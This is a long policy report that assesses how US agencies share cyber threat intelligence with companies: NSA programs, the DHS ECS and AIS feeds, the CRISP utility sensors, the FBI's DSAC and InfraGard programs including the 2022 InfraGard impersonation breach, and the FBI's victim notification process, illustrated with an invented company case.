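In June 2026, the NSA named Bruce Jones to head the Collaboration Center, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026). The center seemed to have strong support. According to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for cyber posts*, Darren Turner, the agency's executive director, had recently said that it and the AI Security Center were at the forefront of the NSA's work.

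Three months later, the NSA began replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. General Joshua Rudd, the agency's director, announced the changes to staff in early September, with 30 days to carry them out. The main aim is to get intelligence to military forces faster. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) cites officials who said that Rudd and his deputy knew that moving so quickly would "break things". They expected the new centers to be fully operational by January 2027. Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said that its success would depend on how the agency carried it out.

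The NSA doesn't appear to have said publicly what happened to the Collaboration Center. In September, Matishak reported that its future was unclear. In November, Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026) described a hiring drive alongside the creation of the five mission centers. The Collaboration Center would fit most naturally in the new cybersecurity center, but the AI Security Center, which the NSA placed inside the Collaboration Center in 2023, could go to the new AI center instead. By October, the NSA was calling the AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center in its announcements (NSA, 2026).

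The reorganization doesn't by itself cancel the center's legal authority or its agreements with companies. Small contractors might notice little change as long as the Defense Department keeps paying the commercial providers that run services such as the web filter. Large companies have more to lose from a disorderly move, because they rely on particular NSA analysts who know their networks and answer their messages.

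## Have automated threat feeds caught attacks that companies would have missed?

An automated threat feed sends indicators straight to a company's security equipment, which blocks or flags anything that matches. It is the main alternative to liaison between people because it runs around the clock and costs little more to provide to a thousand companies than to ten. But companies can also buy feeds from security firms, so a government feed is worth its cost only if it catches attacks that a company's own defenses would miss.

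### The 2011 pilot

In 2011, the Defense Department tested a threat feed with 17 contractors, including Lockheed Martin. The NSA gave the contractors or their internet providers signatures, which are machine-readable patterns that match known malicious software or addresses. According to DHS's *National Cyber Security Division Joint Cybersecurity Services Pilot (JCSP)* (2012), providers used the signatures to scan incoming email and quarantine infected messages, and to block connections to malicious sites so that malicious software already inside a contractor's network couldn't reach the hackers who controlled it.

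Miles reports in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses* that, about halfway through the pilot's planned 90 days, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it had stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. Lynn didn't say how many of them the contractors would have stopped without it.

A Carnegie Mellon University study for the Pentagon found that contractors and their providers detected 52 cases of malicious activity during a test, only two of them using NSA data. The Pentagon kept the study private, but the Washington Post reported its main findings, and Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012) cites these figures from the Post's story. ExecutiveGov, relaying the same story, adds that the companies didn't already have the data behind those two detections.

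Both accounts depend on one newspaper, but Senator Carl Levin confirmed the general finding in March 2012. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012), which he chaired, Levin said Carnegie Mellon had concluded that the NSA provided few signatures the companies didn't already know. In many cases, the companies had also found advanced threats using methods that don't rely on signatures and that the NSA probably didn't know about.

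The evaluators seem to have traced each detection to the data behind it, which is a much better test than counting blocked connections. However, 52 cases is a small sample, and even if they were typical, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 13 percent. The count also gives every case equal weight, although one intrusion by a foreign military could matter more than 50 routine infections. The count is also hard to reconcile with Lynn's "hundreds", unless Lynn was counting individual attempts and the evaluators grouped them.

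The result was probably lower because the participants included the biggest US weapons makers, which have some of the best security teams in the country. Some of what they already knew may have come from the Defense Department, which was sharing threat information with contractors through another program. Carnegie Mellon and the Pentagon thought the service could do more for companies with weaker defenses, according to ExecutiveGov. They also found that internet providers could be trusted with the NSA's secrets.

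### The government's reply

Officials accepted much of the criticism. Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's chief cyber official, said that most partnerships with companies added little to security but that this one could provide "some additional measure of protection" (Reuters' *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012)). General Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, told a House panel that some early results "were not much different" from what companies got on their own. He blamed the government and said it had since learned to share faster. According to Defense Daily, he also said that some companies had rejoined the pilot after initially being unimpressed. Since joining was voluntary, their return is some evidence of improvement, but Alexander gave no new count of detections.

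At Levin's hearing, Alexander described a case in which the NSA, watching from abroad, saw hackers trying to take about 3 gigabytes of data from a defense contractor. NSA staff had to find a way to reach the company, and Alexander compared this to mailing a letter while the attack moved at network speed. He was arguing for faster, more automated defenses, but the case is also a good argument for human liaison. The NSA knew which company the hackers were targeting, and a signature sent to every provider wouldn't have told that company it was the victim.

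### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

DHS took over dealings with the internet providers in January 2012, and the government made the program permanent that May. In February 2013, President Obama ordered DHS to open the program, by then renamed Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS), to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

Under the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program, DHS received indicators from other agencies, checked them, and sent them over classified channels to approved providers, which used them to protect paying customers. When a signature matched, the provider alerted the customer. If the customer agreed, the provider could tell DHS the time of the match, the indicator and the customer's sector, but not the customer's name, according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* (2013). This protected customers' privacy, but it meant that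 DHS couldn't contact a victim after a match.

The program grew slowly. In March 2014, only two providers were operating, and they served companies in the defense, energy and communications sectors. Approving a new provider could take eight months. By that May, 40 companies were receiving the service, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014).

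The weakness that Carnegie Mellon had identified also persisted. DHS sent providers 50 to 60 indicators three times a week, but one provider told the inspectors that most of them were unclassified and available elsewhere. DHS had no system for checking whether its indicators were unique to the program. A DHS fact sheet does quote an unnamed user who praised same-day or next-day indicators, including some for two newly released exploits. But companies can also buy fast indicators, so the praise doesn't show that the service caught attacks they would otherwise have missed.

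DHS opened the service to all US companies and public bodies in 2015. In early 2016, it still had only four providers, including AT&T and Verizon, according to Nextgov's *DHS-Supported Scans of Private Networks Prompt Suspicions of Domestic Surveillance* (2016).

CISA shut ECS down in December 2023. It had sent 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures to a small number of infrastructure companies that year, and it sent none in 2024. Officials told inspectors that classified indicators had cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted" (DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025)). That is discouraging coming from the agency that ran the service, but the word "assumed" suggests that CISA had no firm count of successes, so the closure isn't a second measurement alongside Carnegie Mellon's.

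### Reports from hacked contractors

The Defense Department also learns about attacks by requiring its suppliers to report them. Its Cyber Crime Center (DC3) runs an information-sharing program called the Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment, or DCISE. Contractors can choose whether to join the program, but a standard clause in defense contracts requires them to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects sensitive military information or their ability to provide critical support.

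The report must include when the company found the break-in, which contracts and weapons programs it affects, and what technique the hackers used, according to DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview*. DCISE shares copies with other parts of the government on a classified network within two hours. It limits details that identify the company to those with a specific need, such as counterintelligence investigators. Its analysts then contact the company for more information and help it respond, according to a DC3 brochure.

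DCISE also writes threat reports for other contractors, so a break-in at one company can warn others even if no spy agency saw the attack coming. But the warning comes only after the first company has been attacked, and the 72 hours start only when that company notices. Sharing inside the Defense Department has been uneven too. GAO found that the department hadn't decided whether to tell everyone concerned when cybersecurity service providers detect an incident involving the defense industrial base, and recommended that it improve how it shares information about such incidents.

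### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA's main feed, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), is unclassified and free. DHS launched it in 2016 to carry out the 2015 Act. Companies, agencies and foreign partners send in indicators, and AIS passes them on to the other participants in real time without naming the sender. The inspector general's 2025 review gives these totals, which include defensive measures:

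| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024. Of the 105 participants that remained, 87 were outside the federal government. The number of indicators shared has depended mostly on one or two contributors. It fell sharply in 2022 after a federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million of them stopped. It recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity platform joined that March and began passing on its customers' indicators.

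The recovery is also smaller than it looks. The 2024 total adds together the indicators in AIS's separate public and federal collections. The new partner supplied about 4.4 million indicators to each, which was 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one, so AIS probably counted the same indicators twice. Without this partner, the total would have been about 1.5 million.

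Evidence about quality is limited. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reported that an earlier review, covering 2019 and 2020, found the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". For the 2025 review, inspectors asked 135 participants for their views. Only 10 replied, all of them private organizations, and they found AIS useful. Participants who replied may like the service more than those who didn't. The inspectors also judged a sample of 34 indicators to be timely and adequate, but they didn't test whether any had stopped an attack that a participant would otherwise have missed.

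CISA officials said participants struggle less with the number of indicators than with finding the ones relevant to their industry. A small utility's equipment may have little room for new rules and can't load millions of them. Some security products don't support the latest version of the format AIS uses. CISA now attaches a score to each indicator so that participants can filter out doubtful ones.

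AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, which came to roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. The cost per protected organization could be much lower, because some participants pass indicators on to their own members. In September 2025, CISA said it had no near-term plans to close AIS, even if the 2015 Act expired. It promised to evaluate the program's costs and benefits by June 30, 2026. If CISA keeps AIS, it plans to fold the program into a newer platform, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services.

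### Sensors on utilities' networks

The electricity industry uses a different kind of feed, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP). A participating utility installs a sensor at the edge of its network. The sensor sends traffic data to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government laboratory where analysts with security clearances compare it with classified intelligence and alert the utility if they find a match. The industry's own threat-sharing center manages the program with the Energy Department. Participating utilities serve roughly three quarters of US electricity customers.

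ECS gave classified intelligence to the providers that handled customers' traffic. CRISP instead sends utilities' traffic data to analysts who have the classified intelligence, so the utilities don't need clearances or secure equipment to benefit. The analysts can look for the same hackers at several utilities, and when new intelligence arrives, they can search data they have already collected. They also know which utility the data came from, so they can tell it what they found, much as in human liaison, though a machine collects the data.

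To join CRISP, a utility must be willing to send its data and help pay for the program, which is easier for a large power company than for a small rural cooperative. A sensor at the edge of a network detects little of what happens inside, including on the equipment that controls power. There appears to be no public count of intrusions that CRISP found and utilities had missed, so we can expect better results from its better design but can't confirm them.

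### Why indicators go stale

Hackers can replace most of what an indicator describes. Changing a single character in a malicious file gives it a new fingerprint, and renting a new server takes minutes. If hackers abandoned a hypothetical tenth of the servers still in use each day, 48 percent of the addresses on a list would still be in use after a week and 4 percent after 30 days. This is why a few days spent on declassification can eliminate much of an indicator's value.

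Stale indicators can also do harm. After attackers abandon an address, a cloud company may rent it to an innocent business, and every participant that blocks the address then blocks that business. Old indicators are still useful for searching past records, though. A company that searches its logs from last month for an address attackers were using then may discover an intruder who is still in its network.

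Indicators are weakest against intruders who use a network's own tools, a practice called "living off the land". These intruders log in with a stolen password and use programs already on the network, such as PowerShell, which Windows administrators use to run commands. They may leave no malicious file to fingerprint, and a signature for PowerShell would set off an alarm every time an administrator used it for routine work. If the intruders connect through a hijacked home router near the company, even their IP address can look like an employee's.

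Defenders then have to look for unusual behavior, such as an accountant's login copying the company's password database at 2 a.m. To spot it, they need to know what is normal on their own network, and an outside agency usually doesn't know that. This may be why the contractors in the 2011 pilot found some advanced threats that signatures couldn't catch. An agency can still help by describing how a group of hackers behaves, but someone at the company has to read the description and investigate. Some warnings don't suit a feed because only one company can use them. In the invented case of Halden Optics, no other company could have used the news that hackers had bought a Halden contractor's password.

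## What do the FBI's Domestic Security Alliance Council and InfraGard give their members?

The FBI has 56 field offices, so its staff can get to know companies in person more easily than the NSA's can. They do this partly through two membership programs. The Domestic Security Alliance Council (DSAC) serves the security chiefs of very large corporations, while InfraGard has tens of thousands of individual members who work in critical infrastructure. Members of both get bulletins, briefings and training. They also get to know FBI staff, which may help them more than the bulletins if hackers attack their company.

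### A council for large companies

In the fall of 2005, security chiefs from some of the country's largest companies began meeting with FBI officials. They wanted a domestic version of the Overseas Security Advisory Council, through which the State Department shares security information with American companies abroad. The FBI's director approved the Domestic Security Alliance Council (DSAC) that December. The Department of Homeland Security joined in 2008, and a 2012 charter made the program a joint operation, according to DSAC.

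To join DSAC, a company needs at least $2 billion in annual US revenue, a security department in the United States, and at least six months of contact with its local FBI office. It must also be a for-profit business, unless it works in health care. DSAC's staff check the application, the local FBI office makes a recommendation, and security executives from member companies vote. DSAC tells applicants to expect a decision in four to six months. In its early years, DSAC preferred companies with $1 billion in revenue but didn't require it, so the revenue threshold has risen faster than inflation.

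DSAC's website puts its membership at more than 750 companies, and HSToday's *Domestic Security Alliance Council Marks 20 Year Anniversary* (2025) puts it at more than 800. DSAC says these companies account for nearly two-thirds of US gross domestic product (GDP). That figure probably compares their sales with GDP, which exaggerates their share because one company's sales often include the value of parts it bought from another. Employment is a better guide. The companies employ more than 35 million people, or about a fifth of American workers if all the jobs are in the United States.

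### A program for individuals

InfraGard is older and much more open than the Domestic Security Alliance Council. It began at the FBI's Cleveland office in 1996 and now has more than 40,000 members across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to the FBI's *InfraGard Fact Sheet* (2025). People join as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Applicants must be adult US citizens who work, or used to work, in one of the 16 sectors. The FBI checks their criminal records and searches security databases, but it doesn't give them security clearances. The Department of Justice expects about 11,000 applicants a year.

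The FBI runs InfraGard with the InfraGard National Members Alliance, an independent nonprofit founded in 2003. The alliance supports more than 70 local chapters, which are also nonprofits and work with their nearest FBI field office. The alliance's *2025 Annual Report* lists five staff and revenue of about $947,000. With those resources, the alliance can organize webinars and conferences but can't produce much intelligence of its own.

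| | DSAC | InfraGard |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 2005 | 1996 |
| Members | More than 750 companies | More than 40,000 individuals |
| Who can join | Companies with at least $2 billion in US revenue | US citizens with a past or present job in critical infrastructure |
| Who approves them | FBI staff and a committee of member companies | FBI, after background checks |
| Usual wait | Four to six months | Up to several months |
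| Cost to join | Free | Free |
| Who runs it | FBI and DHS | FBI and a nonprofit |

### The FBI staff behind both programs

The Office of Private Sector at FBI headquarters manages the bureau's side of both programs. Private sector coordinators in the field offices recommend companies for DSAC, work with the local InfraGard chapters, and put members in touch with the right investigators. A DSAC company's coordinator is its main contact at the FBI and can also connect it with DHS.

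Neither program's public material gives the number of FBI employees who work on it. If each field office had one coordinator, that person would cover an average of about 13 DSAC companies and 700 InfraGard members. Some offices may have more than one, but the imbalance would remain. A coordinator could get to know the DSAC companies' security chiefs well, but would struggle to remember the names of all the InfraGard members.

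In the invented case of Halden Optics, an FBI agent needed to reach someone who could reset a contractor's stolen password. If Halden is too small for DSAC but its security manager belongs to the local InfraGard chapter, the coordinator may already have the manager's name and phone number, which could save hours. In its September 2026 cyber strategy, the FBI promised to build such relationships in advance so that it would know "the right points of contact" when it had a warning to deliver. It also told every field office to prioritize direct ties with local businesses.

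### What members receive

The FBI writes several kinds of bulletin for industry. Its Office of Private Sector prepares Liaison Information Reports, often with a field office or another headquarters division. Each report describes a threat, such as a fraud scheme or a way foreign agents approach employees, in plain language for corporate security staff, and usually lists warning signs. The reports are useful for training staff but rarely contain anything a network engineer could search for.

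The FBI's cyber division writes Private Industry Notifications, which describe how hackers are attacking a particular industry and what companies can do about it. One of these, in March 2022, covered attacks on election officials and arrived five months after the attacks. The division also writes FLASH alerts, which are more technical and often include indicators from FBI investigations. Because a FLASH alert goes to many companies, the FBI uses a separate victim notification to tell a particular company that hackers are already in its network.

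The FBI posts many of its notifications and FLASH alerts on a public website, so people can read those without being members. Members can also use a private InfraGard portal, where, according to the FBI's *InfraGard* (2024), they can find advisories, intelligence bulletins and vulnerability assessments and send each other secure messages. Some of this material comes from other organizations. In June 2024, for example, the portal carried an advisory from MS-ISAC (2024), a threat-sharing organization for state and local governments, about a flaw that hackers were already exploiting in products made by the security company Check Point. The advisory was useful to any member who hadn't heard about the flaw, but Check Point already knew about the attacks.

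In the FBI's *Infragard Application*, members agree that the bureau doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the information they receive, and they give up the right to sue over it. They also agree not to share it more widely than intended, which could be awkward when the colleague or supplier who most needs a warning doesn't belong to InfraGard.

Speed is another weakness. In its new strategy, the FBI says it will use automated sharing to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying its partners from days to hours, and then to minutes. Bulletins are unlikely ever to be that fast, because an analyst has to write them and a security manager has to read them.

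Briefings cover a wide range of subjects. The InfraGard alliance and the Office of Private Sector held 11 joint online sessions in fiscal 2025 that reached more than 5,000 members. One dealt with North Koreans who work in IT under false pretenses, and a few others covered hacking or threats to particular industries. The rest covered topics such as human trafficking, cryptocurrency scams, children's safety in online games, and active shooters. InfraGard's Los Angeles chapter has also offered a course on foreign intelligence services, taught by a retired CIA officer.

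DSAC can tailor its briefings more closely. According to DSAC, one member company received a briefing at its own offices for senior executives planning travel to Turkey and China.

### Has a bulletin ever stopped an attack?

Neither DSAC's membership pages nor the InfraGard alliance's annual reports describe a case in which a bulletin stopped an attack. Bulletins may have stopped attacks without anyone knowing, since a company that blocks an address after reading a FLASH alert may never learn whether hackers would have used it. But both programs publish success stories, and a foiled attack would promote them better than anything they now include.

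The InfraGard National Members Alliance's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists a conference on threats to farming, a holiday luncheon and a fundraiser among its chapters' success stories. The Alaska chapter persuaded Walmart to add 2,000 flyers about fraud against the elderly to orders bound for remote communities. The flyers may well have saved some people money, but they were unrelated to foreign hacking.

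The alliance's main statistic for 2025 is 54,149 hours of education delivered to 10,227 students, about 12 times as many hours as the year before. The alliance had stopped charging for courses, so the increase mostly shows demand for free training among security staff. An outside accounting firm reviews the alliance's finances every year, but the annual report contains no mention of an outside review of whether InfraGard's warnings work.

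DSAC's testimonials are somewhat stronger. An executive at Citizens Bank credits the program with helping the bank reach FBI agents in Boston about a large financial crime, the theft of hundreds of people's online banking credentials. Membership probably got the bank to the right investigators sooner, but only after the credentials had been stolen. The company that received the travel briefing says it changed its procedures as a result. That makes the briefing the closest thing to an actionable warning in either program's published stories, although DSAC chose the testimonials and the company is anonymous.

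DSAC could easily collect better evidence. Its 2026 member survey has 19 questions, including how satisfied members are with its programs and how often they log in to its portal. Four are about hosting or speaking at events. None of the 19 is about whether a warning arrived in time, contained anything new or led the company to act. The closest is whether DSAC's programs improve members' "skills or understanding of key issues". The blank survey is public, but DSAC doesn't appear to have published any results.

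The survey would be much more useful if DSAC also asked whether the company had acted on an FBI bulletin in the past year, and whether it had already received the same information from another source. DSAC's members are unusually well placed to answer because they all have professional security departments, many of which also buy commercial threat intelligence.

InfraGard members disagree about the value of what they receive. Several people who said they were members commented on an article by KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site. One said they had never seen InfraGard's information help an organization "get ahead of any threats". Another found the intelligence very useful but said it was available elsewhere. A third said members warned each other informally in near real time, before the news reported the threats. These comments are anonymous, and the article was about a security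 failure at InfraGard, so it may have attracted unhappy members.

Some of InfraGard's supporters also emphasize contacts over bulletins. Saab (2026), a board member of a local chapter, writes in *The Value of InfraGard* that "the real value lies in exchanging ideas". If so, the program may still help during an attack, because a member knows whom to call. But this benefit would be hard to measure, and it depends on how active the local chapter is.

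### How a hacker joined InfraGard

In November 2022, a hacker who used the name USDoD applied to join InfraGard by posing as the chief executive of a major American financial company. The application gave the executive's real name, Social Security number, date of birth and mobile phone number, but an email address the hacker controlled. The FBI approved it in early December. The executive told KrebsOnSecurity that the FBI had never been in touch about the application.

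InfraGard's website required a second login step, but users could get the code by email instead of text message, so the hacker didn't need the executive's phone. The site also had a programming interface that helped members find each other. A friend of the hacker wrote a short program that used it to download every available record. On December 10, USDoD offered to sell a database of more than 80,000 members for $50,000.

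The records were less sensitive than readers might assume from their number. Only 47,000 of them had unique email addresses, according to Fortune (2022), and most contained no Social Security number or date of birth. The hacker's access to the private messaging system was more dangerous. USDoD was still sending messages while posing as the chief executive when KrebsOnSecurity published its article. A security manager who would delete an email from a stranger might trust a message from a prominent executive on a network that the FBI had vetted.

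The FBI seems to have confirmed that the chief executive was a suitable member without checking that the applicant was the chief executive. A call to the phone number on the form would probably have exposed the fraud. One former member recalled in the comments that applicants once had to attend a meeting at an FBI office, where staff created their accounts. The interface made this mistake much more damaging, because it let one false member copy everybody's details. Several commenters complained that they had learned of the theft from the article and not from the FBI, whose job includes telling victims when hackers have stolen their data.

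KrebsOnSecurity later reported that the FBI responded by checking all InfraGard members again and seizing the forum where the hacker had advertised the database. InfraGard also stopped taking new applications for a time. In a November 2023 revision of the application form, the FBI added a formal identity check that follows federal standards, which should make the same trick much harder. But the FBI also removed a requirement for three years' work in critical infrastructure. The identity check also wouldn't stop a real US citizen with a clean record who was secretly working for a foreign government.

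InfraGard now reports about 40,000 members, while the stolen database held twice as many records. The new checks may partly explain the difference, but the two figures may not count the same thing. According to InfraGard's undated *Frequently Asked Questions* page, members never had to renew, so the database may have included many people who had changed careers or lost interest.

DSAC would be harder to enter in this way because an applicant's company must already have a relationship with its local FBI office, and security chiefs at other companies vote on whether to admit it. DSAC's smaller size also makes it safer for discussing sensitive matters. InfraGard has 40,000 readers without security clearances, so the FBI has to assume that anything it posts there could reach the hackers it describes. Better vetting would reduce that risk, but information shared this widely can't be kept secret.

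### Informants and insiders

Civil-liberties critics worry about both what members tell the FBI and what they get in return. In 2008, the journalist Matt Rothschild told Democracy Now! that InfraGard was partly like a "corporate TIPS program", referring to a 2002 government plan to have truck drivers, utility workers and others report suspicious behavior. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, points to Operation Shamrock, a worse case of companies secretly helping the government, in which telegraph companies handed over copies of all cables entering or leaving the United States even though they knew it was illegal.

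The terms of the FBI's application form address some of this criticism. Members don't have to tell the FBI anything, and they promise to respect other people's privacy and civil rights. But the FBI encourages them to share information, and the InfraGard alliance calls them the "eyes and ears" of law enforcement. In its 2025 report, the alliance said the Office of Private Sector would soon begin teaching members how to submit better tips. Critics are therefore right that collecting information is one of InfraGard's purposes.

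How much this threatens privacy depends on what members report. An engineer who sends the FBI a malicious file from a company server reveals little about anyone else, but a bank employee who reports a customer's behavior could reveal a great deal, and the customer might never find out. The alliance's annual report doesn't include the number or subjects of members' tips, so outsiders can't tell which kind is more common.

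Rothschild also reported one whistleblower's claim that the FBI had given members permission to "shoot to kill" under martial law. The FBI denied this and said members had no special powers. A claim this serious needs more than one source. InfraGard advertises much more ordinary privileges. For example, WA InfraGard's *Membership Benefits* says members can qualify for a government program that gives their phone calls priority when networks are overloaded.

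The complaint about privileged access applies more to DSAC than to InfraGard. A company with $2 billion in revenue can get a designated FBI contact and private briefings, while a smaller competitor can't join, and existing members help decide who gets in. The FBI has a practical reason to favor large companies, since it can't build a close relationship with every company, and large ones employ many people and run important services. But revenue is a poor measure of what foreign spies want. A small company with an advanced chip design could be a more attractive target than a restaurant chain that easily meets DSAC's revenue threshold. The chip company's employees could apply to InfraGard instead if they are US citizens.

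## How does the government tell a company that it has been hacked?

A company doesn't have to join a program to get a victim notification. An FBI agent or a CISA employee calls, writes or visits. For many companies this is the first sign of a break-in, according to the Justice Department inspector general's March 2019 *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*. Several people handle the message before it reaches the company, and any of them can delay or lose it.

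### Finding the owner of an internet address

A notification begins with evidence that someone has been hacked. FBI agents may find it during an investigation, or another agency may pass it on from its intelligence. Suppose that in the invented case of Halden Optics, the evidence comes from a seized server instead of an intercepted call. Agents find that the server, which the hackers had rented, connected to an office network on March 20. Its records contain the network's internet address but not Halden's name.

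Halden's internet provider could match the address to a customer. But the Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally prohibits providers from giving customer information to the government without a subpoena or similar legal process, as CISA's *CY2021 Admin Subpoena Summary Factsheet* (2023) explains. The FBI can seek a subpoena because it has an open investigation.

CISA used to have more trouble notifying the owners of vulnerable equipment. Its analysts look for internet-connected devices with known flaws, but they can identify many of them only by IP address, according to CISA's *Privacy Review of Admin Subpoena Procedures* (2023). Because a flaw isn't a crime, law enforcement agencies sometimes had no investigation that would let them request the owner's name on CISA's behalf (Nextgov's *Why CISA wants subpoena authority to probe cyber risks* (2019)). Jeanette Manfra, then a senior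 CISA official, said the agency had "tried many methods" over the years to reach these owners (CyberScoop's *DHS asks Congress for subpoena authority to contact vulnerable asset owners*).

Congress gave CISA its own subpoena power in January 2021, and the agency issued its first two subpoenas later that year, as CyberScoop reported. CISA's *Subpoena Process* requires analysts to have reason to believe that a flaw relates to critical infrastructure and affects a type of device the law covers, and to be unable to identify the owner themselves. The 2019 bill, as introduced, gave CISA seven days to notify an owner after learning the name (WisPolitics' *U.S. Sens. Johnson, Hassan introduce CISA ISP subpoena legislation*). CISA's regional staff make the first contact and then follow up, according to CISA's *Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Function* (2025).

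CISA uses its subpoena power sparingly. In 2022 it issued 122 subpoenas to find the owners of 544 vulnerable devices (CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023)). The power also has gaps that foreign hackers can exploit. It doesn't cover home routers, even hijacked ones. CISA can use it only to trace equipment with a flaw, so it wouldn't help the agency find Halden if the company's only weakness was a contractor's stolen password.

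### Getting approval to call

According to the inspector general's auditors, once the FBI had a victim's name, its cyber watch center, CyWatch, rated the severity of the incident and sent the case to the headquarters supervisor responsible for that threat. If the supervisor approved a notification, CyWatch asked the field office nearest the victim to deliver it.

For more serious incidents, the agencies were supposed to hold a conference call first, to agree on who would contact the victim and what to say. They aimed to hold it within four hours of identifying the incident. If they identified the incident outside business hours and it wasn't urgent, they could wait until the first four hours of the next business day. The call about an incident discovered on a Friday night might not happen until around noon on Monday.

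The intelligence that other agencies gave the FBI was almost always classified Secret or higher, so agents had to get parts of it downgraded before they could tell a company anything useful. Those agencies could also mask an American company's name and internet address. The auditors found that protecting victims' identities had delayed some notifications, and they urged the FBI to work with the NSA on a faster way to request unclassified versions of the intelligence.

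### Finding the right person and being believed

The agent who calls Halden needs to reach someone who can act. The number on the company's website may lead to a receptionist, and the person who runs the network may be the contractor whose password the hackers stole. In one case the auditors examined, the FBI had notified the wrong person.

Technology companies have similar trouble warning their own customers. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, writes that they often have only one email address for a victim (Joyce (2025), in *Cyber Victim Notification Working Group*). Many recipients can't tell a real alert from a phishing email, and some who can don't know what to do next.

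A stranger who claims to be from the government and wants urgent action on a computer problem sounds like a scammer. FBI agents preferred to deliver the news in person unless they already knew the victim. A visit is more convincing than a phone call but slower. Organizations that receive CISA's warnings about vulnerable equipment can check the sender's identity by emailing or phoning the agency (THE Journal's *CISA Offers Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Notifications to Help Avoid Cyber Incidents* (2023)).

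The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major hacks, recommended that cloud companies explore a more ambitious system for the most serious incidents, similar to the "amber alerts" that American phones receive about abducted children. These alerts could reach victims even when nobody had a good phone number for them. But they would need to be hard to fake, because hackers would have an obvious reason to imitate them.

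After the first contact, the FBI often asks the company for its network logs and for permission to monitor its systems to see what the hackers do. The company can generally refuse, and it may simply want the hackers gone.

### The 2019 audit

The auditors interviewed 51 FBI officials, visited six field offices and heard from 14 organizations that had received notifications. They also examined about 20,000 entries in Cyber Guardian, the database the FBI used to track notifications, mostly from November 2014 to December 2017.

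They couldn't calculate how long the FBI usually took to notify a victim because the database was too unreliable. At least 61 notifications were dated before the incidents they concerned. Staff had misspelled some victims' names and entered others in several forms, such as "U.S. Air Force" and "US Air Force", so someone checking whether a victim had already received a call might miss the record.

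Many of the gaps came from how agents requested notifications. The FBI's case management system had a category for these requests, which flagged them for entry in Cyber Guardian. Of the 31 field agents the auditors asked, 29 didn't use the category, and five had never heard of it. Six contractors therefore searched the case files by hand every day for notifications filed under other categories. For the most sensitive cases, they could see that someone had notified a victim but not who the victim was.

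In one national security case, about two thirds of the notifications that the auditors checked were missing from Cyber Guardian. The companies may still have been notified, but the FBI couldn't use its own records to find out whether it had missed any. The FBI said it had not fully entered notifications from national security cases until the end of 2015, so its records of later cases may have been better. DHS apparently left out most of its notifications, and blamed technical obstacles.

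Agents omitted some of the labels deliberately. When they marked an organization as a victim in a criminal case, another FBI office sent it a letter about its legal rights. One agent admitted not marking victims because the letter might upset a delicate agreement to let the FBI monitor their networks. The office didn't send letters in national security cases. In one such case, the auditors identified notifications to 44 victims, none of whom had received the letter about their rights.

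Seven of the 14 organizations said they had received at least one notification too late or with too little detail to do much about the attack. Four were dissatisfied with the FBI overall. One company learned of an attack nine months after it happened. The agent's information was thorough, but the company had trouble finding logs that old and had to hire an outside firm to deal with the break-in.

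The sample of 14 organizations is small, and the auditors chose it from the FBI's own records, so they couldn't hear from any victim the FBI had missed. Notification could therefore work less well than the interviews suggest. However, most of the 14 thought highly of the FBI, and 13 said they volunteered information to their local field office. Some of their complaints may also have been about delays the FBI couldn't control, such as the time before anyone discovered the attack.

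The auditors made 13 recommendations, and the FBI accepted all 12 that were addressed to it. It planned to replace Cyber Guardian with a system called CyNERGY, which would look up a standard identification number for each company and show how long each notification had taken. Two recommendations were still open at the end of 2025, almost seven years after the audit, according to the Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress on Outstanding GAO and OIG Recommendations* (2026). One was to get all of DHS's notifications into the tracking system, and the other was to set a minimum for what a notification must contain. The FBI planned to finish both in fiscal 2026, which ended in September. A recommendation to set standards for timeliness is no longer on the list, so the FBI has presumably adopted some.

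### Why notifications contain so little

Agents told the auditors that a company needs to know which of its internet addresses the attack affected, when it happened, and what to search for in its logs. For Halden, the notice might say, "Your address ending in 114 connected to this server at 2:10 a.m. on March 20." An engineer could check that in minutes, whereas "Foreign hackers may be interested in your company" would give the engineer nothing specific to look for.

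The FBI attributes vague notifications mainly to secrecy, which is reasonable when the missing detail would expose a source. But secrecy doesn't explain all of them. The agent who notified the victim often hadn't worked on the case and knew only what a colleague in another office had written in the request. Some offices wrote much more than others, and FBI policy didn't specify what to include. Better instructions would fix that without declassifying anything, so the years of delay over a minimum standard are hard to excuse.

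Warning a company is much easier when the information isn't secret. CISA's warnings about vulnerable equipment, for example, include the device's manufacturer and model, its internet address, how CISA found the flaw and how to fix it.

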